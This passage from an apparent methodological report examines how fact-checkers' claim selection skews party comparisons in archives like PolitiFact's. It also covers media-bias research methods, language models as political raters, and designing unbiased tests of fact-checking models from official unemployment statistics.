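| January – March 2026 | 32 | 11 | 69% | 0% |

### From a speech to a published verdict

A claim enters a fact-check collection only after someone notices it, judges it checkable, prioritizes it over other claims and publishes a verdict. The share of claims from each party can change at every step.

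PolitiFact's profile on Find Your News lists where its journalists look for claims: transcripts, speeches, press releases, campaign brochures, television, social media and emails from readers. A senator who is on television every week will get noticed more than one who isn't. Some claims have almost no chance of being checked. Adair's team at Duke University went state by state and found that half the states had no political fact-checkers, the Harvard Gazette reported. Facebook's fact-checking programme barred its partners from flagging politicians, so a collection built from that programme would leave out the politicians whom the party counts compare.

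Fact-checkers next consider whether a claim can be checked. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is "rooted in a fact that is verifiable", leaving out opinions and allowing for hyperbole. According to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (2020), the British organisation Full Fact keeps to topics of national interest where reference sources exist and it has expertise. Such rules exclude more statements from whichever party speaks more vaguely.

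The main problem for party comparisons is how checkers set priorities, because they prefer claims that look false. Adair said in 2009 that PolitiFact would check a statement if an official or talk show host seemed to be wrong. PolitiFact says it always looks for "bad information that needs correcting", whoever it comes from. Check Your Fact, another US organisation, similarly looks for claims that are extremely misleading or surprising, according to its *Our Methodology*. PolitiFact also considers who is speaking. It tries to check all sides without keeping count, but Hine (2025) explains in *‘How about a little less Trump?’* that it more often checks the party in power and people who repeatedly make misleading statements.

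Additional true claims are then left out at publication. FactCheck.org doesn't mark statements when it quickly finds enough evidence to support them, and its website shows only statements that went through the full procedure.

Lucas Graves, who watched and worked with fact-checkers for a doctoral dissertation, wrote in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2013 that checkers skip self-evidently true statements and lean toward whatever stands out. Graves thought their ratings could still support cautious conclusions about extreme cases, such as the Republican congresswoman Michele Bachmann. PolitiFact rated Bachmann's first 13 checked statements False or Pants on Fire, and gave those ratings to 60% of all 59 statements it checked. That seems right to me, because selection can leave out a politician's true statements but can't create false ones. Such cases don't show how one party as a whole compares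 with another, though.

Fact-checkers also differ in which claims they choose to check. *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019) recorded which sentences nine fact-checking sources had examined in four debates from the 2016 US election. Of the 5,415 sentences, 880 were examined by at least one source, 492 by only one, 57 by five or more, and one by all nine. A collection from one outlet therefore depends heavily on that outlet's preferences, though these differences don't show partisan bias.

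*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found much more overlap for Trump's statements as president. The Washington Post had checked 77.4% of the statements that PolitiFact checked. Because the sample includes only one speaker, it can't show whether the two outlets would differ in how they choose claims from each party.

### An argument over method

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events have happened. They thought both practices rested on the assumption that facts are never open to interpretation, so a politician who contradicts the checker must be lying.

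The complaint that fact-checkers bundle several claims under one rating has some support. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (2021) examined a random sample of 858 checks and found that 279 of them did this, though it judged PolitiFact favourably overall. Bundling can distort a count of false ratings by party. Suppose 20% of each party's claims are false, but one party's politicians make two claims in every statement and the other's make one. If the errors are independent, 36% of the first party's statements will contain a falsehood, compared with 20% of the second's.

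Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that the critics drew their examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, which introduced selection effects into their own work. Amazeen also argued that they generalised too far and did not quantify some of their complaints, and added a study showing that fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent with one another. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that shared political bias could explain such agreement as easily as shared access to the truth.

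Whether agreement between fact-checkers supports their verdicts is a separate question from how they select claims. On selection, I think the critics have the stronger argument. A flaw in the critics' sample doesn't fix the flaw in PolitiFact's. Two fact-checkers' verdicts can also be compared only on claims that both chose, so high agreement isn't evidence about the claims that both passed over.

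### What selection does to the numbers

A preference for checking false claims doesn't by itself ruin a comparison between parties if the evaluator compares odds instead of percentages. The *odds ratio* between two parties is one party's odds of a false claim divided by the other's.

In the running example, the odds of a claim being false are 0.25 for Party A (200 false claims to 800 true) and 0.67 for Party B (400 to 600), so the odds ratio is 2.67. Suppose a fact-checker checks 50% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones, regardless of party.

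- Party A: 100 false and 80 true claims, so 56% of its checked claims are false.
- Party B: 200 false and 60 true claims, so 77% of its checked claims are false.

Both percentages are far above the real 20% and 40%. But the odds ratio among the checked claims is (200/60)/(100/80) = 2.67, the same as among all the claims. If the checker took only 1% of the true claims, the collection would be 93% false for Party A and 97% for Party B. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to under five, but the odds ratio would still be 2.67.

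To see why, write s_F for the share of a party's false claims that the fact-checker picks, and s_T for the share of its true claims. With a base rate of p, the odds among the checked claims are:

odds among checked claims = p/(1 − p) × s_F/s_T

Dividing Party B's odds by Party A's gives:

**observed odds ratio = real odds ratio × (s_F/s_T for Party B) / (s_F/s_T for Party A)**

If s_F/s_T is the same for both parties, the last term is 1 and selection leaves the odds ratio unchanged. This holds even if the fact-checker checks Party B's claims twice as often, as long as it doubles the rates for true and false claims alike. So the counts alone don't show whether the percentages are skewed, whether they are uneven, like the 68 to 23 of early 2025, or nearly equal, like Ostermeier's 191 and 179.

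An odds ratio doesn't show how often each party is wrong. A ratio of 2.67 fits parties that are wrong 20% and 40% of the time, but it also fits parties that are wrong roughly 2% and 5% of the time.

#### When selection differs by party

Now suppose the parties are equally accurate, each making 250 false claims out of 1,000. The fact-checker checks 10% of each party's true claims, but 20% of Party A's false claims and 50% of Party B's.

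- Party A: 50 false and 75 true claims, or 40% false.
- Party B: 125 false and 75 true claims, or 62.5% false.

The odds ratio among the checked claims is 2.5 entirely because the fact-checker is 2.5 times as likely to pick a Party B falsehood as a Party A one.

The selection of claims can skew a collection without any partisan intent. Suppose each party makes 200 false claims and 800 true ones, but 50 of Party A's false claims are blatant and 150 of Party B's are. A fact-checker who picks half of the blatant falsehoods, a tenth of the mild ones and a tenth of the true claims will have a collection that is 33% false for Party A and 50% false for Party B. The odds ratio is 2, although the parties make equally many false claims and the fact-checker applied the same rule to both. Party B may still be worse in the sense that more of its false claims are blatant.

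The formula also gives the amount of selection needed to explain an observed gap. In Ostermeier's count, the odds ratio for ratings of Barely True or worse is 3.4. If the parties were equally accurate and the ratings were correct, PolitiFact's preference for false claims over true ones must have been 3.4 times as strong for Republicans as for Democrats. If the real odds ratio was 2, a preference 1.7 times as strong would be enough. It isn't possible to tell from the archive alone which of these is correct.

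The Center's 2013 count also gives an odds ratio of 3.4. For the first ten months of 2025, the ratio is about 13, or about 9 without Trump. If PolitiFact selected claims only on their truth throughout and kept the same standards, the real odds ratio between the parties must have grown nearly fourfold. Part of that growth may be real. But a rule of returning to people who have misled before makes their next false claim more likely to be checked than the same claim from someone else, which works against a party that has more such people in prominent posts.

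### Does PolitiFact check one party more?

*Fact-checks focus on famous politicians, not partisans* (Greene, Pisharody and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful test of whether party affects how many fact-checks a politician receives. Earlier counts included only politicians whom PolitiFact had already checked. This study covered the members of Congress from 2018 to 2021, most of whom had no checks, for a total of 2,170 member-years (one member in one year).

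Members received an average of 0.38 checks each per year, but a fifth of them received 90% of the total. Senator Bernie Sanders received more than all the members from 22 states combined. West Virginia, Wisconsin and Vermont have 2.5% of the US population, but their members received 23% of the checks.

Greene and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how party affected the number of fact-checks a member of Congress received each year. They controlled for the member's leadership role, mentions in Associated Press stories, Facebook followers and posts, the toxicity of those posts, the share of links to low-quality news sites, years in Congress, and whether PolitiFact had an office in the member's state. Being a Republican was associated with 0.033 more checks a year (95% interval −0.094 to 0.160), and adding controls for state and year barely changed this estimate. Leaders, a group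 that included recent presidential candidates, received about two more checks a year than other members. Members with more press coverage also received more checks.

This is good evidence that PolitiFact doesn't simply target Republicans in Congress. It doesn't quite show equal treatment, because the interval includes an excess of up to 0.16 checks a year, about 42% of the average member's total.

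The sample also leaves out presidents, and Trump received 54 of the 130 checks of Republicans in the first ten months of 2025. Still, the conservative counts suggest that prominence and power matter there too. In the first nine months of 2024, under a Democratic president, Trump received at least 57 of the 107 Republican checks, leaving at most 50 for all other Republicans, compared with 75 for Democrats. In early 2025, with Trump in office, other Republicans received 44 and Democrats 23. Graham (2025) tries to show targeting in *When ‘Fact-Checkers’ Are Weaponized Partisan Public Relations*, but one comparison in it also suggests that prominence and power matter. From January to late October 2021, Joe Biden's first year as president, PolitiFact checked Biden 34 times and Trump 24 times.

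The control for low-quality links can also be challenged because it relies on ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a private site whose judgments a conservative critic need not accept. If the site rates right-wing outlets unfairly low, the regression could attribute some fact-checks to link quality when Republicans actually received them because of their party. I don't think this objection changes much, because Greene and colleagues also found little difference between the parties before adding any controls.

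A more serious problem is that the study counts checks without looking at verdicts or at which of a member's claims PolitiFact picked. Greene and colleagues conclude that selection is unlikely to create partisan bias in measures built from fact-checks, but equal numbers of checks don't establish that. Suppose the two parties in the earlier example, with 250 false claims each, both have 125 claims checked. The fact-checker picks 50 false and 75 true claims from Party A, and 100 false and 25 true claims from Party B. The study's method would find no bias, yet the collection would be 40% false for Party A and 80% false for Party B.

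*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* looks at the contents of the collections instead, using 35,014 statements checked by PolitiFact and the website Snopes. The 88.1% figure given earlier, for mentions of Democrats, is a difference in odds. The odds of mentioning Republicans were 26.5% lower for false statements than for true ones. In a further analysis that combined these mentions with the amount of anger, disgust and contempt in the wording, false statements leaned pro-Republican on average, while true ones leaned pro-Democratic.

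That pattern could arise because fact-checkers seek out falsehoods that help the right, or because more of them are in circulation. The study does not determine which explanation is correct, and suggests that doing so would require a representative sample of all circulating misinformation. By the formula above, that sample would give only s_F for each party. An evaluator would also need a sample of true claims to get s_T.

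### Sampling that allows a comparison

The cleanest way to avoid bias in selecting claims is to not let fact-checkers choose them. Instead, an evaluator lists every sentence in a set of debates or speeches, uses a written rule to mark the checkable claims without seeing who spoke, and randomly draws the same number from each party. Debates suit this well because both sides answer similar questions at similar length.

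The sample can be small if the gap between the parties is large. By the sample-size formula given earlier, about 80 claims per party are enough to detect a difference between base rates of 20% and 40%, while detecting a difference between 20% and 25% takes about 1,090. More claims are needed if speakers repeat themselves.

A random sample of claims includes many that nobody would bother to dispute, and it gives a remark at a thinly attended hearing the same weight as a line from a convention speech. To measure how much falsehood voters hear from each party, researchers should sample claims in proportion to their audience. Psychologists who choose headlines for experiments must also decide what their sample should represent.

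Fact-checkers could add a random sample to their normal output. Greene and colleagues propose random checks of members of Congress, stratified by state and seniority so that obscure members are fairly represented. They also want fact-checkers to record which statements they considered and the criteria they used to call a statement checkable.

Such a log would help even a hostile critic. The Federalist's *How PolitiFact Slants Its Truth Ratings Against Republicans* (2016) argues that PolitiFact's choice of statements hurts Republicans, but concedes that it is "extremely hard" to pin down what PolitiFact declines to check. A useful log would record each claim's speaker and source, and for rejected claims, the step at which they were rejected and why. An outsider could then compare how often each party's claims pass each step, and check a random sample of the rejected claims.

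#### Weighting by the chance of selection

If the fact-checker knows each claim's chance of selection, it can favour suspicious claims and still get an unbiased estimate. It weights each checked claim by one divided by that chance, so a claim with a 10% chance counts as ten claims.

The chance that a claim is checked has to depend on something known before the check, so it can't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose screeners sort all claims into "suspicious" and "ordinary". The fact-checker then checks a random half of the suspicious claims, giving each a weight of 2, and a random tenth of the ordinary ones, giving each a weight of 10.

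| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious claims | 200, of which 150 false | 400, of which 300 false |
| Ordinary claims | 800, of which 50 false | 600, of which 100 false |
| Suspicious claims checked | 100, of which 75 false | 200, of which 150 false |
| Ordinary claims checked | 80, of which 5 false | 60, of which 10 false |
| Share false, unweighted | 44% | 62% |
| Share false, weighted | 20% | 40% |

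For Party A, the weighted number of false claims is 75 × 2 + 5 × 10 = 200, and the weighted number of true claims is 25 × 2 + 75 × 10 = 800. The weighted share of false claims is therefore 20%, which matches the real share.

The unweighted odds ratio in this table is 2.0 rather than 2.67, even though the screeners treated the parties alike in one sense, since 75% of the claims they found suspicious were false for both. Chouldechova's identity implies that, with equal precision and unequal base rates, they wrongly suspected a larger share of Party B's true claims. More of those claims therefore entered the collection, which made Party B look more accurate than it was. Selecting claims by suspicion thus differs from selecting them by whether they are true, and an unweighted odds ratio from a real archive can be too low as well as too high.

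Weighting can magnify the effect of a wrong verdict. Party A's five false ordinary claims stand for 50, so one wrong verdict among them moves the estimate by one percentage point. Weighting also cannot account for claims that had no chance of selection, such as politicians' posts under Facebook's old rule. Nobody knows the selection chances for PolitiFact's existing archive. A researcher could estimate them for debates, where the full transcript shows which claims the checkers passed over, but only from features that the transcript records.

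### What a model takes over from the archive

A language model trained on fact-checks will learn the fact-checker's selection of claims along with the facts. In the first worked example, 56% of Party A's checked claims and 77% of Party B's were false, but the real figures for ordinary speech are 20% and 40%. A model perfectly calibrated on the checked claims will therefore, on average, overstate the chance of falsehood for both parties when used on ordinary speech.

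If the selection rates are known, multiplying the model's odds by s_T/s_F, here 10%/50% = 1/5, corrects for selection. Party B's average odds fall from 3.33 to 0.67, a probability of 40%, and Party A's fall from 1.25 to 0.25, a probability of 20%. If selection differed by party, each party needs its own correction. Without separate corrections, a model trained on the two equally accurate parties would estimate that Party B's claims are false 62.5% of the time and Party A's 40%.

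Testing on held-out claims from the same archive won't reveal the problem, because those claims went through the same selection. It can also misstate the error rates. The true claims in an archive are mostly ones that looked doubtful enough to check, so a model will probably flag a larger share of them than it would of ordinary true claims. The false ones tend to be conspicuous, so the measured miss rate is probably too low. If one party's true claims look more doubtful to the fact-checkers than the other's, the test may show a gap in false positive rates that wouldn't appear in a random sample.

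Some developers deliberately train systems to copy fact-checkers' choices of which claims to check. *Automatic Fact-Checking Using Context and Discourse Information* (2019) describes one such system, which was trained to mimic a particular organisation's choices by learning to predict those of several organisations at once. Such a tool saves journalists time, but if an organisation scrutinises one party more heavily, the tool will also select more of that party's claims, and those claims may then be used to train the next model.

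Imbalances other than party can also carry over from a fact-check collection to a tool built on it. Greene and colleagues warn that a tool built on PolitiFact's data may do badly on the kinds of claims that less prominent politicians make. A buyer who wants to check statements by state legislators, for example, should test the model on a random sample of those statements, even if it scores well on PolitiFact's archive.

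## Comparing coverage with an independent record: methods from media-bias research

Researchers who study the news media faced the selection problem long before anyone audited a language model. In 2008 the Center for Media and Public Affairs, the group that later counted PolitiFact's ratings, analysed television news about the two US presidential candidates. According to Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced*, 72% of the statements about Barack Obama were negative, against 57% of those about John McCain. The networks may have been harder on Obama, or he may have had a worse few weeks, in which case even-handed networks could have produced the same figures. The percentages can't show which explanation is right, because researchers saw only what the networks aired.

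Tim Groeling, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses the term "unobserved population" for the stories that journalists passed over. Fact-check archives similarly leave out the claims that fact-checkers passed over. To fill this gap, a researcher needs a record of what an outlet could have reported, and that record can't depend on what the outlet did report.

### Polls and press releases

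Television networks pay for their own presidential approval polls, so a researcher can list every result, including those that never aired. Groeling (2008) did this in *Who's the Fairest of them All?* for ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox News from January 1997 to February 2008. CBS was 35% less likely to report a five-point drop in Bill Clinton's approval than a similar rise, but 33% more likely to report a drop than a rise for George W. Bush. Fox's *Special Report*, by contrast, was 67% less likely to report a rise than a drop for Clinton, and 36% more likely to report a rise than a drop for Bush.

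Covering presidents of both parties helps the study distinguish partisan bias from a preference for bad news. A newsroom that preferred bad news would report more drops for both parties' presidents, and CBS didn't. But the statistical significance of the results varied between networks, and approval polls are a narrow kind of story.

Press releases offer a larger pool of material to compare with coverage. Haselmayer, Wagner and Meyer (2017), in *Partisan Bias in Message Selection*, took 1,496 party press releases from the last six weeks of Austria's 2013 election campaign and checked whether eight daily newspapers used each one the next day. Plagiarism-detection software narrowed about 270,000 release-article pairs to 1,785, which coders then read. A survey asked readers to rate how likely they were ever to vote for each party, from 0 to 10. The estimated chance that a newspaper would use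 a party's release was 1.2% when its readers' average rating for that party was 1.5, and 6.4% when the average was 5.

Haselmayer and colleagues also scored each release for news value, giving points for features such as a powerful author, conflict or surprise. Readers' preferences had the most effect on coverage of the most newsworthy releases and almost none on coverage of the least newsworthy. If language models behave similarly, a test built from trivial claims could miss a bias that appears on the claims people argue about.

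### Newspapers and the unemployment rate

Official statistics can also serve as the independent record. *Partisan Bias in Economic News* (Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder, 2010) compared official figures on unemployment, inflation, the budget deficit and the trade deficit with the number of stories about each in 101 US newspapers from 1996 to 2005, under Clinton and then Bush. If a newspaper slants its coverage to protect Democratic presidents, high unemployment should increase its coverage of unemployment less under Clinton than under Bush.

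The difference in coverage between the two presidencies varied a lot by newspaper. In the *Fresno Bee*, a one-point rise in unemployment added 0.87 percentage points less to the share of stories on unemployment under Clinton than under Bush, although the subject made up only 1.35% of the paper's stories on average. In the *New York Times*, it added 0.075 points less under Clinton.

To see whether such differences follow a newspaper's politics, Larcinese and colleagues measured how readily each paper endorsed Democratic candidates. Their main model is, in words:

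share of stories on unemployment = the paper's usual level + its usual response to unemployment + its usual response to a Democratic president + an effect of each month on all papers + φ × (unemployment rate × Democratic president × endorsement lean)

The full model also controls for the number of articles. "Democratic president" is 1 under Clinton and 0 under Bush, and the endorsement lean is higher for papers that favour Democrats. If φ is negative, pro-Democratic papers play down high unemployment under a Democratic president, relative to papers that endorse Republicans.

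When the unemployment rate was one percentage point above average, papers that strongly favoured Republicans ran about 10% fewer stories on unemployment under Bush than under Clinton, while papers that strongly favoured Democrats ran about 7% more. Coverage of inflation showed no such pattern. Coverage of the trade deficit showed a weak one, which disappeared when the *New York Times* was excluded.

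Larcinese and colleagues claim to measure only the newspapers' positions relative to one another. Their model removes whatever all newspapers did in the same month, so if every newspaper had protected Clinton equally, φ would be zero. Similarly, an evaluator who compares ten language models only with each other can rank them but can't detect a lean that all ten share.

A longer history can get closer to an absolute measure of bias. Before 1965, the *Los Angeles Times* gave more coverage to high unemployment and inflation under Democratic presidents than under Republican ones. After 1965, the difference disappeared. Otis Chandler had become publisher in 1960 and moved the paper away from its Republican past. California's voters didn't shift nearly as fast as the paper's endorsements, which suggests the change came more from the newsroom than from readers.

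### Offering every journalist the same story

Hans Hassell, John Holbein and Matthew Miles created a potential story themselves so that they didn't have to search for unpublished ones. As they explain in Good Authority's *Journalists may be liberal*, they collected the addresses of more than 13,000 political journalists at US newspapers and emailed them an interview request from an invented candidate for the state legislature. They randomly varied whether the candidate was liberal or conservative. Among journalists who named a political leaning in a survey, eight in ten were liberals or Democrats, yet liberal and conservative candidates were equally likely to get a reply. According to the paper, as quoted by the blog Hot Air, the reply rate for strong conservatives was only 0.4 percentage points lower than for strong progressives.

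The experiment's outcome was whether a journalist replied, so a newsroom that ignored conservatives would show up as a lower reply rate for them. Hot Air misread this design when it objected that fewer than a quarter of the journalists answered and that the result might therefore describe a self-selected group. A better objection is that answering an email takes little effort. The experiment doesn't show which interviews editors would have printed, or how the same journalists treat a story that could damage a candidate.

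The abstract of a talk, Hassell (2018), provides some contrary evidence. It seems to describe an earlier stage of the project and reports that journalists were more willing to cover candidates who shared their ideology and party. Analyses change for good reasons between a talk and a paper, but a reversal this large shows why an evaluator should choose the comparison before seeing any results. Pashler and Heriot, in *Perceptions of newsworthiness are contaminated by a political usefulness bias*, found that people's judgments of newsworthiness depend partly on political usefulness. They warn that the usual rules of balance, such as calling both sides for comment, do not correct bias in which stories are chosen.

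### Rating what the articles say

An outlet can cover both parties equally often and still treat one of them worse. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Budak, Goel and Rao (2016) collected 803,146 articles that 13 major US news outlets and two political blogs published in 2013. Software picked out the 14% about politics, and 749 online workers rated a sample of 10,502 as positive, neutral or negative towards Democrats, and separately towards Republicans. The main analysis uses only ratings from workers who couldn't see which outlet had published the article.

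On a scale from −1 (good for Democrats, bad for Republicans) to 1 (the reverse), the *New York Times* averaged −0.05 and Fox News 0.11. One step on the rating scale, such as from neutral to somewhat positive, equals 0.5. Fox's news reports averaged only 0.03, while its opinion pieces averaged 0.28. Scandals were the main exception. Almost 10% of Fox's political articles were about Democratic scandals and 1.5% were about Republican ones, compared with 4% for each in the *Times*.

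These ratings measure tone. An accurate report of a Republican's bribery conviction counts as left-leaning because it is negative towards Republicans, and an invented report of the same crime counts as left-leaning too. The scandal figures can't show whether Fox ran too many stories about Democrats or the *Times* too few, because nobody has a full list of that year's scandals to compare the coverage with.

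### Why a place on the left-right scale says nothing about accuracy

Another family of methods compares news outlets with politicians. In *A measure of media bias* (2005), Groseclose and Milyo counted how often outlets and members of Congress cited various think tanks. If a newspaper cites a liberal think tank twice as often as a conservative one, and a moderately liberal senator does too, the newspaper gets roughly that senator's score. Every outlet they examined scored to the left of the average member of Congress, except the *Washington Times* and Fox's *Special Report*. In 2010, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied the same idea to phrases. They identified expressions that one party prefers in congressional speeches, such as "death tax" for the estate tax, and counted how often newspapers used them.

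Scores like these can put outlets in a plausible order, but they don't measure accuracy. Suppose two newspapers each cite a liberal think tank's estimate of what a tax cut will cost. If one copies the number correctly and the other gets it wrong by half, both still receive the same score. Now suppose that conservative think tanks have better figures on some issue. A newspaper that always cites the best figures will look conservative on that issue, and the method will count this as bias. Gelman (2007), though fairly impressed by the study, argued that "bias" implies a departure from some unbiased position or from the truth, and that Groseclose and Milyo measure neither.

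The position of the centre also depends on the yardstick. Puglisi and Snyder (2015) compared newspapers' positions on ballot propositions with citizens' votes and found that US newspapers sit almost exactly at the median voter of their state. So newspapers can be left of Congress but in the middle of the electorate. According to the Niskanen Center, a later study found that Groseclose and Milyo's method made all the outlets it covered look more moderate or conservative in later years, which could be because either the outlets or the politicians moved. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* objects that Groseclose's model allows for bias in the media but not in the politicians used as the yardstick.

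#### Language models as raters

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to place 408,464 television news episodes on such a scale. GPT-4o rated a sample of 10,000 episodes, cut into segments of about 800 words, from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). A smaller network was trained to reproduce those ratings and then scored the rest. On a set of 250 segments, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average rating from three trained human assistants. The correlation for the congressional-phrase method was only 0.225, probably because television presenters don't talk like members of Congress.

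If GPT-4o leans left, it might rate Fox News as more extreme than it is. Dutta and colleagues therefore re-rated the 10,000 episodes with Grok, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, which earlier research had described as differing in political lean. Grok's scores were more extreme in both directions, Gemini's were closer to the centre, and Llama's were slightly further left. The main findings held with every model, including the finding that Fox was more conservative than MSNBC was liberal.

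Some of these findings depend more on the rater than others do. From 2017 to 2020 the average scores were 74.9 for Fox and 34.3 for MSNBC, or 24.9 and 15.7 points from the neutral score of 50. If GPT-4o gave truly neutral segments 54.6 instead of 50, the two stations would be equally far from neutral. MSNBC's move of 11.8 points to the left after the 2016 election is more reliable, because a constant error in the midpoint cancels out in comparisons of a station with itself. Using several models makes a midpoint error less likely but can't rule out one they all share.

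The study also used GPT-4o to label segments as "fact-based reporting" based on their style. The label went to 16.6% of Fox segments, 32.9% of MSNBC's and 49.4% of CNN's. These percentages don't measure how often each network was right, because a segment can recite false figures in a neutral tone.

### Building a test from official statistics

An evaluator can test a fact-checking model's accuracy with the design that Larcinese and colleagues used, replacing story counts with the model's verdicts. The evaluator writes the claims and labels them true or false using the official series, so no journalist or fact-checker has chosen which claims to test.

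State unemployment rates work well because the US has many states and governors of both parties. For each governor's term, the evaluator can write a true claim about whether unemployment fell or rose, or a false claim that asserts the opposite. A claim that unemployment fell favours the governor's party, and a claim that it rose favours the other party.

The evaluator needs equal numbers of terms in which the rate fell under Party A, rose under Party A, fell under Party B, and rose under Party B. Half the terms in each group get a true claim and half get a false one. Each party then has as many true and false claims in its favour as the other, and as much good news as bad. A model that tends to reject good news will therefore hurt both parties equally. The changes should also be of similar size in all four groups, since a fall of three points is easier to remember than a fall of half a point.

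One claim per term is enough. A model with wrong information about a term will probably reject the true claim about it and accept the false one, so including both would count one mistake twice.

#### Rules for dates and baselines

Suppose a Party B governor takes office with unemployment at 6.0%. It climbs to 7.0% by the six-month mark and ends the term at 6.3%. Unemployment rose by 0.3 points over the full term, but it fell by 0.7 points if the count starts six months in, on the theory that a new governor can't be responsible for the first months. An evaluator who picks the starting date case by case can make either party's record look better.

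Such choices have changed published results. Larcinese and colleagues found that papers with more Democratic readers reacted more strongly to budget deficits under Bush than under Clinton, compared with papers that had more Republican readers. When they used the previous quarter's deficit instead of the current one, the effect shrank by about half and lost statistical significance. Their unemployment result held up under the same change.

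Before generating any claims, the evaluator should therefore write down:

- the start and end month of each period
- whether the rates are seasonally adjusted
- whether to use first-published or revised figures
- the smallest change that counts as a rise or a fall

Each claim should state its dates, so that the model and the evaluator judge the same thing. This makes it clear whether the claim is true, but the selection rule still determines which claims enter the test. Someone should also read a random sample of the claims, because automatic methods make simple mistakes. When Larcinese and colleagues read 229 of the articles their keyword search had found, 26 were false matches, many of them about unemployment abroad.

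#### A worked example

An evaluator generates 400 claims in this way, 50 true and 50 false for each of the four statements in the table. The results are invented.

| Claim | Favours | True claims wrongly flagged | False claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment fell under a Party A governor | A | 4 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Unemployment rose under a Party B governor | A | 6 of 50 | 14 of 50 |
| Unemployment fell under a Party B governor | B | 9 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
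| Unemployment rose under a Party A governor | B | 11 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The model is right on 320 of the 400 claims, or 80%. To compare its errors by direction, the evaluator asks which party each error helps. Party A gains when the model flags a true claim that favours B or misses a false claim that favours A:

- errors that help Party A: 20 wrong flags + 30 misses = 50 of 200 claims, or 25%
- errors that help Party B: 10 wrong flags + 20 misses = 30 of 200 claims, or 15%

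The difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an evaluator needs about 250 claims in each direction, or 500 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this size. Neighbouring states go through the same recessions, which makes their claims less independent, so the evaluator needs more than 500.

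This result could also arise without ideological bias. If unemployment really does fall more often under Party A's governors, a model that lacks the figures for a particular term might reasonably predict a fall whenever the governor belonged to Party A. Because the test contains equal numbers of rises and falls, those predictions would produce errors that favor Party A. To check for this, the evaluator can repeat the test with the official figures in the prompt. Any lean that remains can't come from missing figures. If the lean disappears, the model is relying on the governor's party when it lacks information, which still matters to a buyer who plans to use it without a source of data.

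#### What the test costs

The test covers only what official statistics cover, so it can't check claims about what a senator said in private, why a bill failed, or whether a candidate took a bribe. A model that is accurate on unemployment may be inaccurate on other topics, and its errors may lean in a different direction. Puglisi and Snyder found US newspapers to the left of their state's median voter on many social issues and to the right on many economic ones. Economic claims alone would have given a misleading picture of those papers, so the evaluator should add series on crime, immigration and health where they exist.

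Generated claims are also plainer than political speech. If one party's slogans change how a model responds, a sentence about a state's unemployment rate won't reveal the effect.

The test also can't estimate how often real politicians are wrong, because the evaluator deliberately made half its claims false. If the same model flags 38% of Party B's actual statements and 24% of Party A's, the test can show whether the model is biased toward one party when it judges statistical claims, but not how often each party makes false statements.

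## What the share found false says about who gets checked

Official statistics can supply test claims about unemployment, but they can't show whether PolitiFact singles out one party when it decides what to check. Economists who study discrimination face a similar problem, because they can see which loans a bank made and which cars the police searched, but not everything the loan officer or the police officer knew. Two of their tests need only totals. A *benchmark test* compares how often each group receives some treatment, which for a fact-checker means the share of each party's claims that it checks. An *outcome test* compares how often the treatment proves justified, which here means the share of each party's checked claims that turn out false.

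### The missing denominator and Becker's way round it

Most complaints about PolitiFact's choices rest on a benchmark test, which requires the number of claims that PolitiFact could have checked from each party, and nobody has that number. Researchers who study policing have had to work around the same problem. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes one team that estimated who was on the road from the drivers not at fault in two-car crashes, and another that used stops made at night, when officers can't easily see a driver's race. For politicians, a researcher could count officeholders, speeches or sentences, and each count would give a different checking rate.

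Even a perfect count of each party's claims wouldn't show whether a checker is biased. If one party makes dubious claims more often, an even-handed checker will check a larger share of that party's claims.

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at results instead. He reasoned that if a bank's loans to black borrowers are repaid more often than its loans to white borrowers, the bank is applying a double standard by lending to black applicants only when they are exceptionally safe. In policing, a lower rate is the sign of a double standard, because people want to avoid being searched. If searches of black drivers turn up drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching black drivers on weaker evidence.

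Becker's reasoning about searches also applies to fact-checks. If PolitiFact checked Republicans on weaker suspicion than Democrats, it would check more Republican claims that turn out to be true, and the share found false would be lower for Republicans. That share is higher for Republicans in every count described earlier. By this reasoning, PolitiFact has required stronger grounds to check a Republican than a Democrat, and so has checked Republicans too little. On this test, the high share of false ratings is evidence against the usual complaint that PolitiFact checks Republicans too much, although some critics cite it as proof of unfair selection.

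### Infra-marginality

The outcome test can wrongly suggest discrimination, a well-known flaw that Simoiu and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical example. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers can tell the high-risk drivers from the low-risk ones, and they search anyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers. Under the outcome test, the lower rate suggests discrimination against black drivers, even though the officers applied the same threshold to everyone.

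The test fails because a threshold describes the borderline case, while a success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including people far above it. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*. Ideally, a researcher would compare only the borderline cases, but can't identify them from totals.

The same thing can happen with political claims. Call a claim's *suspicion* the probability that it is false, given everything the checker knows before checking it. Suppose the claims of the two invented parties, with their base rates of 20% and 40%, fall into four levels of suspicion:

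| Suspicion | Party A's claims | Party B's claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 750 | 500 |
| 30% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 50 | 300 |

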